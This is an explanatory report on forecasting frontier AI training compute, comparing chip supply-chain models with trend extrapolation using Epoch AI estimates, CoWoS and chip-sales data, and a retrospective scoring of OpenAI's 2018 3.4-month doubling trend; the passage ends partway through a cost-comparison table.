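# Forecasting AI training compute: chip supply-chain models and trend extrapolation

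## What is being forecast, and how the two methods work

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Researchers count it in FLOP (floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication) and rate chips in FLOP/s, the number of these operations a chip can perform per second. A frontier training run is one of the largest, by training compute, at a given date.

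Models trained with more compute have tended to perform better, and money for the chips and electricity in a large run has to be committed well in advance, so developers and investors want to know how big future runs will be. Regulators do too. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ FLOP. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, argues that the threshold would need regular increases to stay aimed at the frontier, which requires predicting where the frontier will be.

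Forecasters mostly predict AI training compute in one of two ways. In trend extrapolation, they fit a growth rate to past training runs and extend it. In a supply-chain model, they estimate how many silicon wafers, packages and memory stacks the industry can produce, convert these into a number of chips, and then estimate how much of the resulting computing power one developer could put into one run.

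The two methods can give different forecasts. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from a research institute that keeps public databases of AI models and chips, the training compute of frontier language models has grown 5x a year since 2020, while the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5x a year since 2024. Training compute can grow faster than the supply of new computing power for a while, because a leading developer can take a growing share of the world's chips and train for longer, but not indefinitely.

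### Counting the operations in one run

The standard estimate multiplies four numbers:

> training compute = number of chips × FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds

Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. If 100,000 H100s average 40% of that peak for 90 days (7,776,000 seconds), they perform 100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000, or about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI has listed xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

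Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's theoretical peak that training achieves. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* lists the main reasons it is well below 100%: processors wait for data from memory, data takes time to cross the network between chips, and developers cannot split every workload perfectly. Epoch AI considers 30–50% typical for large runs, while Erben and colleagues give a range of 20–60%. The example falls to 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 20% utilisation and rises to 4.7 × 10²⁶ at 60%. Duration varies less, as recent frontier runs have usually lasted two to four months.

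A chip's peak speed also depends on the length of the numbers it processes. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers and about twice as many on 8-bit numbers. The European Commission (2025), in its guidelines for companies that fall under the AI Act, and Epoch AI, in its database, both count every operation equally, whatever the length of the number. The same 100,000 chips over the same 90 days would therefore perform 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP if the developer trained in 8-bit numbers at the same utilisation.

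Someone who knows the design of the model can skip the hardware and count operations directly. Running one token (a word or piece of a word) forward through a language model takes about two operations per active parameter, and the backward pass that adjusts the parameters takes about twice as many again. That makes six in all, so

> training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

A model with a trillion active parameters and 52 trillion training tokens would need about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the same as the hardware example. The shortcut is fairly accurate. Erben and colleagues compare its estimate for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with a detailed count of 4.06 × 10²⁵. They also cite earlier work in which the hardware method and the operation count differed by at most a factor of two.

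Few developers of closed models publish either set of inputs. When they don't, Epoch AI works from press reports about chips and training time, or infers the compute by comparing the model's benchmark scores with those of models whose compute it knows. Some of the outcomes used to check forecasts are therefore estimates of this kind.

Differing definitions of training compute also add some uncertainty. The European Commission counts pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of private synthetic data, including discarded samples. It excludes evaluations, failed experiments, and exploratory research that helps only through what people learn from it. It accepts estimates with an overall error margin of 30%. Epoch AI records total compute, including pre-training, and lists fine-tuning in a separate column.

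### From wafer to working chip

A supply-chain forecaster has to know where the 100,000 chips come from. Production begins with a wafer start, when a wafer, a silicon disc 300 mm across, enters the factory. For the leading AI chips, that factory almost always belongs to the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. The factory prints dozens of identical processors, called dies, on each wafer. Some are defective, and the fraction that pass testing is called the yield. According to Epoch AI's methodology for chip components, yield is typically 50–85% at the most advanced processes, and lower for larger dies.

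Working dies go on to CoWoS, TSMC's packaging process, which joins one or more processor dies to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) on a shared base. Three companies make nearly all of that memory: SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Packaging has its own failures, and a failed package takes the attached die and memory with it. Putting the steps together for a chip with one processor die:

> chips = logic wafers × dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield

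If a wafer holds 60 dies, with a die yield of 70% and a packaging yield of 97% (round numbers for illustration), it gives about 41 finished chips, so 100,000 chips take roughly 2,450 logic wafers. They also take 8 million gigabytes of memory, at 80 GB per H100, and enough CoWoS wafers (the wafer-sized bases on which chips are packaged) to hold 100,000 packages. Chips with two processor dies, like those in Nvidia's later Blackwell generation, need twice as many logic wafers at the same die size.

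Each step also takes time. In its estimates for 2025, Epoch AI assumes that the logic die is fabricated about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships, and that the chip is packaged about 8 weeks before shipment, by which time the memory has been bought. Its fuller methodology uses 10 weeks for logic, but counts from the completed wafer and so excludes the wafer's time in the factory.

Shipped chips still have to be installed in a data center. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, reported in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and it had cut that to weeks by the end of the year. Sixteen weeks from die to shipment, a quarter for installation and a 90-day training run add up to about 42 weeks, so a forecaster with good data on today's wafers can forecast most of a year ahead. Beyond that, the forecaster has to predict how much capacity the factories will add.

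Each finished chip needs logic, packaging and memory in fixed proportions, and extra supply of one does not make up for a shortage of another. Output therefore equals the smallest of the three ceilings:

> chips = min(chips the logic allows, chips the packaging allows, chips the memory allows)

Suppose that in some month the industry has enough logic wafers for 500,000 chips, packaging for 200,000 and memory for 250,000. It can finish only 200,000 chips, so packaging is the binding constraint, meaning the input that limits output at that time. Doubling the logic wafers would not raise output. Raising packaging capacity by half, to 300,000, would raise output by only a quarter, to 250,000, because memory would then be the binding constraint. One sign that an input is binding is that AI chips already use most of its supply. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips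 used about nine-tenths of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), but only around a tenth of its most advanced logic.

The binding constraint can change because suppliers expand at different speeds and chip designs change. Nvidia's B300 has 288 GB of memory and the H100 has 80 GB, so the memory needed for 18 H100s is enough for only five B300s. The limit set by logic wafers is also somewhat flexible, because phones and computers use most of the advanced ones. Epoch AI thinks Apple alone probably takes more of TSMC's 3-nanometre wafers than all four AI designers together. The number of wafers AI chips could get therefore depends partly on how many their buyers could bid away from other products, which can't be determined from factory data alone.

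### From the world's chips to one run

The compute stock is the total of all chips sold to date, and the flow is the sales in a given period. To add different chips together, Epoch AI converts them into H100-equivalents (H100e) by dividing each chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by that of an H100. Google's TPUv7, for instance, counts as about 2.3 H100e. Epoch AI does not subtract retired chips because it reasons that sales have grown so fast that old chips make up little of the total. Most of its sales estimates are uncertain by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction.

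A supply-chain forecast of one run then takes this form:

> training compute = world compute stock × developer share × run fraction × utilisation × time

Here the stock is measured in FLOP/s. Developer share is the fraction of the world's AI compute that one developer can use, and run fraction is the fraction of that developer's compute used for a single final training run.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives figures for the first two terms. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. About 16 million of these were working if installation lags sales by one quarter, or about 12 million if it lags by two. OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million H100e, or 10–15% of the working total.

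With 16 million H100e at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each, a developer share of 10% and a run fraction of 20%, a training run would use 320,000 H100e. At 40% utilisation over 90 days, they would perform about 10²⁷ FLOP. The 20% is an illustrative guess. A run fraction of 5% would give 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and one of 50% would give 2.5 × 10²⁷, a tenfold spread from one term that outsiders can rarely observe. Developers also need chips to serve customers and run experiments, and the split can change quickly.

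Developer share and run fraction cannot exceed one, which limits how long the faster of the two growth rates given earlier can last. In an example from Epoch AI, two leading developers start with a combined 20% of the world's compute, and their share grows by about a third each year. It doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% within five. After that, their compute can grow little faster than the world's. A trend line fitted to the years of rising share does not show this limit, whereas in a supply-chain model the forecaster has to state the share explicitly.

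### A straight line through the logarithms

Trend extrapolation needs much less information. If a quantity multiplies by the same factor every year, its logarithm rises by the same amount every year, so the points fall on a straight line:

> log₁₀(training compute) = a + b × year

The forecaster finds the a and b that best fit past runs and reads future values off the line. The yearly growth factor is 10 to the power b, so a slope of 0.7 means about 5x a year. In Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, a fit of this kind on publication dates gave 4.8x a year, with a 90% interval of 4.1x to 5.6x. The line accounted for 91% of the variation in the logarithms. That is a close fit to the past, though a close fit is weak evidence that the causes of the growth will last. When the same analysis held every run's length at one year, growth fell to 3.2x, which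 suggests that part of the trend came from longer training, and few people expect runs to go on lengthening past a year. (The second fit rested on only 19 models, and its interval was wide.)

Most of the judgement in trend extrapolation lies in choosing which models to include. A database of notable models contains many small academic systems that were not built to be among the largest. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024), a study based on Epoch AI's database, began with 796 models, kept the 276 that had compute estimates and appeared between October 2015 and the end of 2023, and then drew its main results from 45 that had been at the compute frontier. A narrow rule like that keeps the sample relevant but leaves fewer points, so one unusual training run can change the fitted trend.

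The choice of sample can change the estimated growth rate. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems*, which measures dollars instead of FLOP, found that the cost of the final training run grew about 3.1x a year across 124 systems published from 2009 to 2022, but about 1.6x a year for large-scale systems since September 2015. Because the samples differ in both system size and start date, the gap cannot be attributed to either one alone. More data can also change the estimate. Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* used about ten times as many models as an early OpenAI analysis and found that compute doubled about every 6 months, where OpenAI had found 3.4 months.

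The start date of a trend line matters most when the growth rate has recently changed. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew roughly 6x in 2023, the year after ChatGPT's launch, and has grown about 2.5x a year since. A trend line fitted to data from 2023 onward includes that surge, so it is too steep for the years that followed.

Differences that look minor on a chart of the past become large a few years out, because the growth factor multiplies by itself each year:

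| Growth per year | Doubling time | After two years | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 7.6 months | 9x | 243x |
| 4x | 6.0 months | 16x | 1,024x |
| 5x | 5.2 months | 25x | 3,125x |

If two forecasts start from the same training run but assume compute grows 3x and 4x a year, they differ by less than a factor of two after two years, which is hard to distinguish from noise in the data. After five years they differ by more than a factor of four. Even within the 90% interval of Epoch AI's fit of 4.8x a year, total growth over five years ranges from about 1,200x to 5,500x.

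### Scoring a forecast

Percentages are a poor measure of errors this large. A forecast ten times too high is off by 900%, and one ten times too low by only 90%, although both missed by the same factor. Log error treats them alike:

> log error = log₁₀(forecast ÷ outcome)

A perfect forecast has a log error of 0. An error of +1 means the forecast was ten times too high, −1 means it was ten times too low, and a factor of two is about ±0.3. If actual growth is 3x a year and the forecast was 4x, the log error grows by 0.125 each year and reaches 0.62 after five. Dividing the error by the number of years gives a fairer comparison between forecasts made one and ten years ahead.

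A supply-chain forecast multiplies its terms together, so its log error is the sum of their log errors. If a forecaster estimates the world's stock at double its true value and the run fraction at half its true value, the two errors cancel. The total can therefore hide errors in the terms, so it helps to score the intermediate predictions (wafers, packages, chips sold) wherever a forecaster published them.

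The training compute that a forecast is checked against is usually an estimate too. Epoch AI grades its estimates as confident, likely or speculative, with 90% intervals of about 3x, 10x and 31x in either direction, or 0.5, 1 and 1.5 in log10 units. It graded its estimate for GPT-4, which rests on secondhand reports of hardware and training time, as speculative. Mismatched dates add a smaller error. If compute grows 5x a year, it grows about 1.5x in three months, so comparing a forecast for the end of training with a model's release three months later shifts the log error by 0.17. A log error of 0.3 against a speculative estimate is therefore weak evidence that the forecast was wrong, but an error of 2 would be hard to attribute to uncertainty in the estimate.

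## Training compute and chip supply since 2020

Forecasts of training compute are hard to check because the companies involved publish little data. Most frontier developers keep the size of their training runs private, and TSMC does not disclose its packaging capacity. Among the chip designers, only Nvidia has given much detail on how many AI chips it has sold. Outside researchers have estimated the rest and have since revised some of their figures several-fold.

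### The largest known training runs

Each model in this table had the largest known training run at its release, though for GPT-4.5 this is true only under the later estimate of its training compute. The table leaves out a few models that briefly held the record between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis of the estimate | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | May 2020 | 3 × 10²³ | Operation count from published model size and data | High |
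| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2 × 10²⁵ | Secondhand reports of hardware and training time | Low-precision |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra (Google) | December 2023 | 5 × 10²⁵ | Hardware details and benchmark scores | Low-precision |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10²⁶, later about 3 × 10²⁶ | Hardware and training time | High-precision, then revised |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | February 2025 | 6 × 10²⁵, later about 4 × 10²⁶ | Benchmark scores, for the first figure | Low-precision, then revised |
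| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | Scaled up from Grok 3 | Rests on an assumed scale-up |

GPT-3's figure comes from the formula in the previous section. OpenAI reported that the model had 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, and six times their product is 3.15 × 10²³. The figures for GPT-4 and Gemini, and the first ones for Grok 3 and GPT-4.5, come from Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, which also graded them "high-precision" or "low-precision". The later figures come from *Power & grid demand*, a dashboard on data-center electricity that republished the largest runs in Epoch AI's database in June 2026. The dashboard rounds exponents to one decimal place, so Grok 3's 10²⁶·⁵ could be anything from 2.8 to 3.5 × 10²⁶. In September 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run.

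Record training compute rose about 1,600-fold from GPT-3 to Grok 4, or 4.2x a year for just over five years. Growth was about 4.5x a year up to GPT-4 and 3.9x a year after it, an apparent slight slowdown. But if GPT-4 took twice the estimated compute, which is well within the uncertainty, the two rates become 5.8x and 2.9x. If it took half the estimate, growth sped up instead. The endpoints are therefore much better evidence of the average growth rate than of whether it changed.

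The newest model does not always use the most training compute. According to the June 2026 figures, OpenAI trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, with about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well below the total for the earlier GPT-4.5. This is probably because OpenAI put more effort into further training of a smaller model.

### How firm the training figures are

Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of 33 models had high-precision estimates of training compute for only nine and no figure for eight. For OpenAI's o1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, Epoch AI concluded only that training compute was probably above 10²⁵ FLOP, based on each model's performance and the hardware its developer had available.

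Seven of the nine high-precision figures are based on developer-reported compute or an operation count. The largest of these is 5.2 × 10²⁵, a preliminary figure for Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, which was still in training. All figures above that in the table are based on hardware, benchmark scores or comparison with another model.

When Epoch AI has only benchmark scores for a model, it estimates the model's training compute from those scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against training compute, using models whose compute is known, and finds the compute that corresponds to the model's score. The final estimate is the median across benchmarks. To test the method, Epoch AI hid the true compute of known models one at a time and estimated it from their scores. The average error was a factor of 2.2, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.0. The estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times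 too high, and the one for Llama 3.1 405B was about a third too low.

Estimates of training compute based on benchmarks can be far too low. The estimate for GPT-4.5 was 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the later figure is about six times higher. The method assumes that a model uses its compute as efficiently as the models used to fit the curve, so it underestimates compute for less efficient models and overestimates it for models with better algorithms. Epoch AI did not apply the method to Gemini 2.0 Pro because that model came out later than the others and its compute would have been overestimated. Epoch AI also excluded reasoning models such as o1, which use extra computation when they answer.

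Some estimates of training compute rely on vague remarks about cost. Anthropic's comments suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train, which Epoch AI converted into a range of 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Hardware-based figures are usually better, but they also depend on assumptions. Grok 3's estimate fell by about a third despite its high-precision grade. For Grok 4, Epoch AI combined what it knew about Grok 3's training with an assumption about how much xAI had scaled it up, and estimated 246 million H100-hours. At an H100's peak speed, those hours would yield 8.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The published 5 × 10²⁶ therefore implies 56% utilisation, above the usual 30–50%, unless xAI did some of the training in 8-bit numbers. At 40% utilisation the total would be 3.5 × 10²⁶, below the later figure for GPT-4.5, so it isn't certain that Grok 4 used the most training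 compute even among models with estimates.

### The gap in 2026

The June 2026 figures do include one closed model from 2026, the software company Cursor's coding model Composer 2.5, at about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It is the smallest of the eight runs listed, and none of the 2026 flagship models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google is among them. It is far more likely that Epoch AI had no figures for those models than that it thought they took less compute than Composer 2.5. According to Epoch AI's *AI Models*, major models usually enter the database within two weeks of release, but its charts show only those it can estimate, which depends on what developers make public.

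Missing estimates substantially reduce the count of models known to exceed 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI found that Grok 3 was the first model in its data above that threshold, and projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027. The June 2026 figures contain three, and they do not include Claude Opus 4, which had a speculative estimate of 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in the mid-2025 list.

Training runs much larger than Grok 4's were possible by November 2026. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known AI data center had the computing power of 1.5 million H100 chips at that time. At 40% utilisation, it would perform about 4.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days, roughly nine times Grok 4's total. It is not publicly known whether any developer has used a site that way.

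Grok 4's estimated 5 × 10²⁶ is best read as a minimum for the 2026 record. A forecast below it was too low, unless the estimate itself is too high, but a forecast above it can't yet be scored. For example, had the record kept growing 5x a year after July 2025, it would have reached about 3 × 10²⁷ by September 2026. A forecast of that value would have a log error of +0.8 against Grok 4 but might still have been right.

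### Packaging, chips sold and the world's stock

The chip supply data have fewer such gaps. The chip rows below add up quarterly estimates that Epoch AI made in January 2026, except for the 2025 values, which use its later total of about 20 million H100e.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoWoS capacity at year-end (wafers a month) | 13,000–16,000 | 35,000–40,000 | 65,000–75,000 |
| AI chips sold in the year (million H100e) | 1.3 | 5.3 | about 13 |
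| World stock at year-end (million H100e) | 1.6 | 6.9 | about 20 |
| Growth of the stock over the year | n/a | 4.4x | 2.9x |
| OpenAI's computing capacity (GW) | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.9 |

The packaging figures are ranges that Epoch AI took from SemiWiki, a semiconductor industry site, and TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm. At the midpoints, capacity grew 2.6x in 2024 and 1.9x in 2025. The ranges extend only about 10% either side of the midpoint, but two sources that follow the same industry reports could share a mistake.

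These are monthly rates at the end of each year, so they can't be used directly to check a forecast of yearly output. Multiplying the 2025 year-end midpoint by 12 gives 840,000 wafers, but capacity grew throughout the year. After allowing for that growth and for the eight weeks between packaging and shipment, Epoch AI estimated that 580,000–625,000 wafers were available for chips produced in 2025. An accurate forecast of annual output could therefore look about 30% too low if it is compared with 12 times the year-end rate.

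Nvidia sold about 0.9 million H100s in 2023, plus 0.1 million H800s, a version it made for China. In 2024 it sold about 2.7 million H100s and H200s, an updated model with more memory. By late 2025 its Blackwell chips, each equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, made up most of the computing power it sold.

The estimated total for 2025 has risen with each update. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, which launched the data in January 2026, put the stock at more than 15 million H100e. The quarterly estimates from later that month add up to 18 million, but they include Nvidia's chips only up to 26 October. With the quarter complete, the total is about 20 million. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* also says that the five largest designers had shipped about 20 million chips by late 2025, but it counts physical chips rather than H100e. The two numbers are close only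 because the stock includes millions of chips weaker than an H100 and millions that are stronger, which roughly offset each other.

### From 3.3x to 2.5x a year

In January 2026 Epoch AI reported that the world's total AI computing capacity had grown 3.3x a year since 2022 (90% interval 2.7x to 4.1x), but the figure measures growth in quarterly sales. In October it published a lower figure for quarterly sales, 2.5x a year since 2024. The second figure is lower because it leaves out 2023, when sales grew roughly 6x.

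The January estimate is a single trend fitted to sales since early 2022, so it averages the 2023 surge, when Nvidia was bringing out the H100, with the slower growth that followed. Growth of 6x in one year and 2.5x in each of the next two gives a total of 37.5x, close to the 36x from three years at 3.3x, so the same data can support either description.

The slowdown was already visible in the January data. Between the first quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the computing power sold per quarter rose from about 0.9 to 3.9 million H100e, or 2.6x a year. Extending the January trend for two years from the end of 2025 would have predicted growth of 10.9x, compared with 6.3x at the later rate. If the later rate holds, the base-10 log error would be 0.24.

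Gaps in coverage also affect the 2024 figure. The dataset covers Nvidia from 2022 and Google from late 2022, but Amazon, AMD and Huawei only from 2024. Epoch AI says these three accounted for less than 10% of production in early 2024 and that leaving them out earlier barely changes the growth rate. In its own table, however, they made up about a quarter of the computing power sold in the first quarter of 2024. Leaving them out lowers growth since 2022 by only about 0.2x a year, but the effect is larger for 2024 alone. Between the last quarters of 2023 and 2024, sales grew 3.6x with the three included and 2.9x without them.

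In an earlier estimate that covered only Nvidia, Epoch AI found that total computing power had grown 2.3x a year since 2019. Published growth rates for roughly the same quantity therefore include 2.3x, 2.5x, 3.3x and 6x, and a supply-chain forecaster who uses one of them also adopts its start date and list of companies.

The stock of chips reflects changes in sales with a delay. It grew 2.9x in 2025, while sales grew about 2.5x, because it contained so few chips from before the surge. If sales keep growing 2.5x a year, the stock's growth will gradually slow to the same rate.

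It isn't clear whether growth has slowed further since. Epoch AI sees some evidence that it has, but the change is not statistically significant and may reflect a pause between chip generations. Nvidia had started shipping its next generation, Rubin, but had booked no Rubin sales in the quarter that ended in July 2026. Google's chip shipments are evidence against a slowdown. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page, whose sales data were last updated on 24 November 2026, reports that shipments of Google's TPU chips through its partner Broadcom doubled between the second and third quarters, to 2 million H100e. That is about 2.5 times its estimate for all of Google's chips a year earlier.

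### How the chip figures are made

Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates the chip sales of Nvidia, by far the largest seller, from the revenue the company reports for AI computing each quarter. It splits the revenue among chip models using executives' comments on earnings calls, then divides by an estimated average price for each model. The prices are the weakest part of the estimate because most come from press reports and analysts, and some buyers pay for whole servers.

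Shipment figures from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, provide one good check on Epoch AI's model. He said that by October 2025 Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) and 3 million Blackwell chips outside China. The model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million. The log errors are only +0.03 and −0.07, but a Blackwell chip provides much more compute than a Hopper chip, so the model's total falls short of Huang's by about 0.9 million H100e, or roughly 5% of the world's stock.

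The other estimates are rougher. For Google, Epoch AI works out what the company paid Broadcom and divides that by the estimated price of each chip. For Huawei, it combines outside analysts' figures. It is least confident in its numbers for Amazon, whose chips make up about a tenth of the stock. The Amazon entries are the same for each quarter of 2024, so they evidently come from dividing a yearly total and can't show changes within a year.

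The H100e unit in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* does not account for memory or the connections between chips, which matter a great deal when a model is answering users. Epoch AI's newer index of the capacity to run AI agents includes both, and it grew 4.6x in a year while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6x. H100e remains the more natural measure for forecasting training compute, because training compute is a count of operations.

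### OpenAI's disclosed capacity

In a rare disclosure, OpenAI said that its computing capacity was 0.2 GW in 2023, 0.6 GW in 2024 and about 1.9 GW in 2025, growing about 3.1x a year. Its computing power will have grown faster, because newer chips do more work per watt. Epoch AI estimates that leading chips become about 40% more energy-efficient each year. If OpenAI's whole fleet improved at that pace, its computing power grew about 4.3x a year. That is close to the growth rate of compute in record-setting training runs, but it is probably an upper estimate, since the fleet also contains older chips.

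The power figure of 1.9 GW is consistent with Epoch AI's estimate that OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025. Data centers draw roughly twice the rated power of their chips, so an H100, rated at 700 watts, needs about 1.4 kW, and a Blackwell B200 needs about 0.95 kW per H100e. With 1.9 GW, OpenAI could therefore run about 1.4 million H100e if it had only H100s and 2 million if it had only B200s. A mixed fleet would fall between the two, as Epoch AI's estimate does. This isn't necessarily independent confirmation, since Epoch AI may have used the same disclosure. It is also unclear from the disclosure whether the figure is capacity at the end of the year or the average over it, and for a company growing threefold a year the two can differ by a factor of more than 1.5.

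### Supply-side data inside the training record

The compute estimates for GPT-4, Grok 3 and Grok 4 all start from a number of chips and a length of time, which supply-chain forecasts also use in their last steps. Comparing forecasts with these estimates is therefore a weaker test of the supply-chain method than it looks. Suppose a forecaster correctly predicts that a developer will have 100,000 H100s and assumes a 90-day run at 40% utilisation. Anyone who later estimates the compute from the known cluster size and the same assumptions will get the same answer. If the run really lasted 60 days, both numbers will be 50% too high, but the forecast's measured log error will still be 0.

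Trend extrapolation has the same problem less directly, because it fits a line to points that researchers estimated in this way. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a study of more than 500 systems, found that the training compute of the most notable models had grown 4.1x a year since 2010, mainly because developers built larger clusters. That is very likely true, but where researchers estimated a model's compute from its cluster, the two agree partly because of how the estimate was made.

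The overlap is smallest for operation counts, but those are available only up to about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well below the current record. Packaging capacity and chip sales have no such overlap because their estimates don't depend on beliefs about a particular training run. Analysts estimate packaging capacity from the packaging industry, and Epoch AI derives chip sales mostly from revenue. Epoch AI's sales estimates are also more precise, mostly within about 0.18 in log10 units, compared with 0.5 for its most confident grade of training estimate. If a forecaster published intermediate wafer and chip numbers, those can therefore be scored more strictly than the forecast of the final run's size.

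## OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling and Ajeya Cotra's 2020 spending model

In 2018 Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, then at OpenAI, fitted a growth rate to the compute used in past training runs. Two years later Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, projected how much a developer would spend on its largest run and how much compute each dollar would buy. Extrapolated to 2025, the OpenAI trend is about 50,000 times too high. Cotra's figure for 2025 is about 20% too low, although some of that accuracy was luck.

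### Fitting the 3.4-month doubling

In OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), Amodei and Hernandez reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing more than 300,000-fold. That rate is 11.5x a year, which they rounded to 10x. Moore's law, under which computing power doubles about every two years, would have given only a 7x increase since 2012. The first version of the article gave a doubling time of 3.5 months, according to the text that AI Impacts, a forecasting research group, copied at the time.

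The chart behind the fit, OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, covers well-known results that used a lot of compute for their time and had enough published detail for an estimate. An early one is AlexNet, an image-recognition network trained in 2012 on two consumer graphics cards in under six days. OpenAI estimated its training compute at about 0.0058 petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The highest point on the chart is AlphaGo Zero, the Go-playing program that DeepMind published in October 2017. It used 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet, or about 1,700 petaflop/s-days (1.5 × 10²³ FLOP).

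Amodei and Hernandez counted operations where a paper allowed it and otherwise used the hardware method, assuming GPUs ran at about a third of their peak speed. They aimed for estimates within a factor of two or three of the true value. Where they could use both methods, the results were close: 0.0054 and 0.0058 petaflop/s-days for AlexNet, and 22 and 31 for a search over network designs.

Some points on the chart required more judgement. Google's 2016 translation system appears at 79 petaflop/s-days, but the published training details give only about 2.5. Amodei and Hernandez multiplied by roughly 30 because the production version used far more data. This adjustment shortens the doubling time between AlexNet and the translation system from about 5.5 months to about 3.5, which matches the headline rate. The trend also depends on which results are included. Training the original transformer,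 the design behind today's language models, took only 0.089 petaflop/s-days in June 2017, about 20,000 times less than AlphaGo Zero four months later. OpenAI listed it separately, among results that needed little compute.

Amodei and Hernandez attributed the growth mainly to researchers finding ways to use more chips at once and being willing to pay for them. From 2012 to 2014, most results used one to eight GPUs. From 2014 to 2016, large-scale results used 10 to 100, and after that new training methods and Google's TPU chips made even larger training runs possible.

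OpenAI did not forecast compute for any particular year in "AI and Compute." It wrote that the trend could continue for several more years and that it would be a mistake to be confident it wouldn't continue in the short term, but that past trends could not show how long it would last. A later addendum extended the data back to 1959 and found a doubling time of about two years until 2012. The growth rate had therefore already changed abruptly once, which gave some reason for caution.

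### Extending the trend to GPT-3 and to 2025

The extrapolation could reasonably start from at least two places. One is AlphaGo Zero, the largest run on OpenAI's chart. The other is the line that Lohn and Musser (2022) drew through the data in *AI and Compute*, written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank. That line reaches 20,000 petaflop/s-days in May 2020, when GPT-3 came out. Both rows below use the 3.4-month doubling, and the outcomes are estimates of the compute used to train GPT-3 (3.15 × 10²³ FLOP) and Grok 4 (5 × 10²⁶ FLOP).

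| Line | GPT-3's release, May 2020 | Log error | Grok 4's release, July 2025 | Log error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From AlphaGo Zero | 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | +2.4 | 2.6 × 10³¹ FLOP | +4.7 |
| Lohn and Musser's | 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP | +0.7 | 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP | +3.0 |

Lohn and Musser's line is about 50 times below AlphaGo Zero's compute in October 2017. This is probably because a line fitted to many points runs through the middle of them, and OpenAI's chart includes some small runs, such as a 2013 Atari-playing system that used 200 times less compute than AlexNet. A forecaster who wanted to predict the compute of the largest run would have had good reason to start from AlphaGo Zero instead, but the forecast would have been much less accurate.

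About half of the upper row's 2025 error had built up by GPT-3's release. In the preceding 31 months, the trend implied 555x growth, but record training compute only about doubled. Afterwards training compute grew 4.2x a year while the extrapolated line kept rising 11.5x, so the error grew by another 0.44 orders of magnitude a year. Uncertainty in the outcomes makes little difference, since even a tenfold mistake about Grok 4's compute would leave an error of at least 3.7 orders of magnitude. Correcting the doubling time from 3.5 to 3.4 months also matters little, since it changes the 2025 figure by a factor of 1.7.

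A training run of 2.6 × 10³¹ FLOP, completed in 90 days at 40% utilisation, would need about 8 billion H100s, roughly 400 times the world's stock of AI chips at the end of 2025.

### When the money and the chips would run out

Lohn and Musser asked how long the 3.4-month trend could last before it became too expensive. They priced compute at the advertised rate for Google's TPU v3, which took about 57 hours and cost about $450 to deliver one petaflop/s-day. They assumed the chips always ran at full speed, which understates the cost. This put the cost of training GPT-3 at $1.65 million, although they thought $4.6 million was closer to the truth. A model on the trend line at the end of 2021 would have needed just over a million petaflop/s-days and cost more than $450 million.

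They then compared the rising cost with some of the most expensive science projects in history:

| The largest run on the trend line would cost as much as | Date |
|---|---|
| The National Ignition Facility, a US fusion laboratory ($3.5 billion) | October 2022 |
| The search for the Higgs boson ($13.25 billion) | May 2023 |
| A year of the Apollo program, as a share of today's GDP (about $450 billion) | October 2024 |
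| The entire US GDP | June 2026 |

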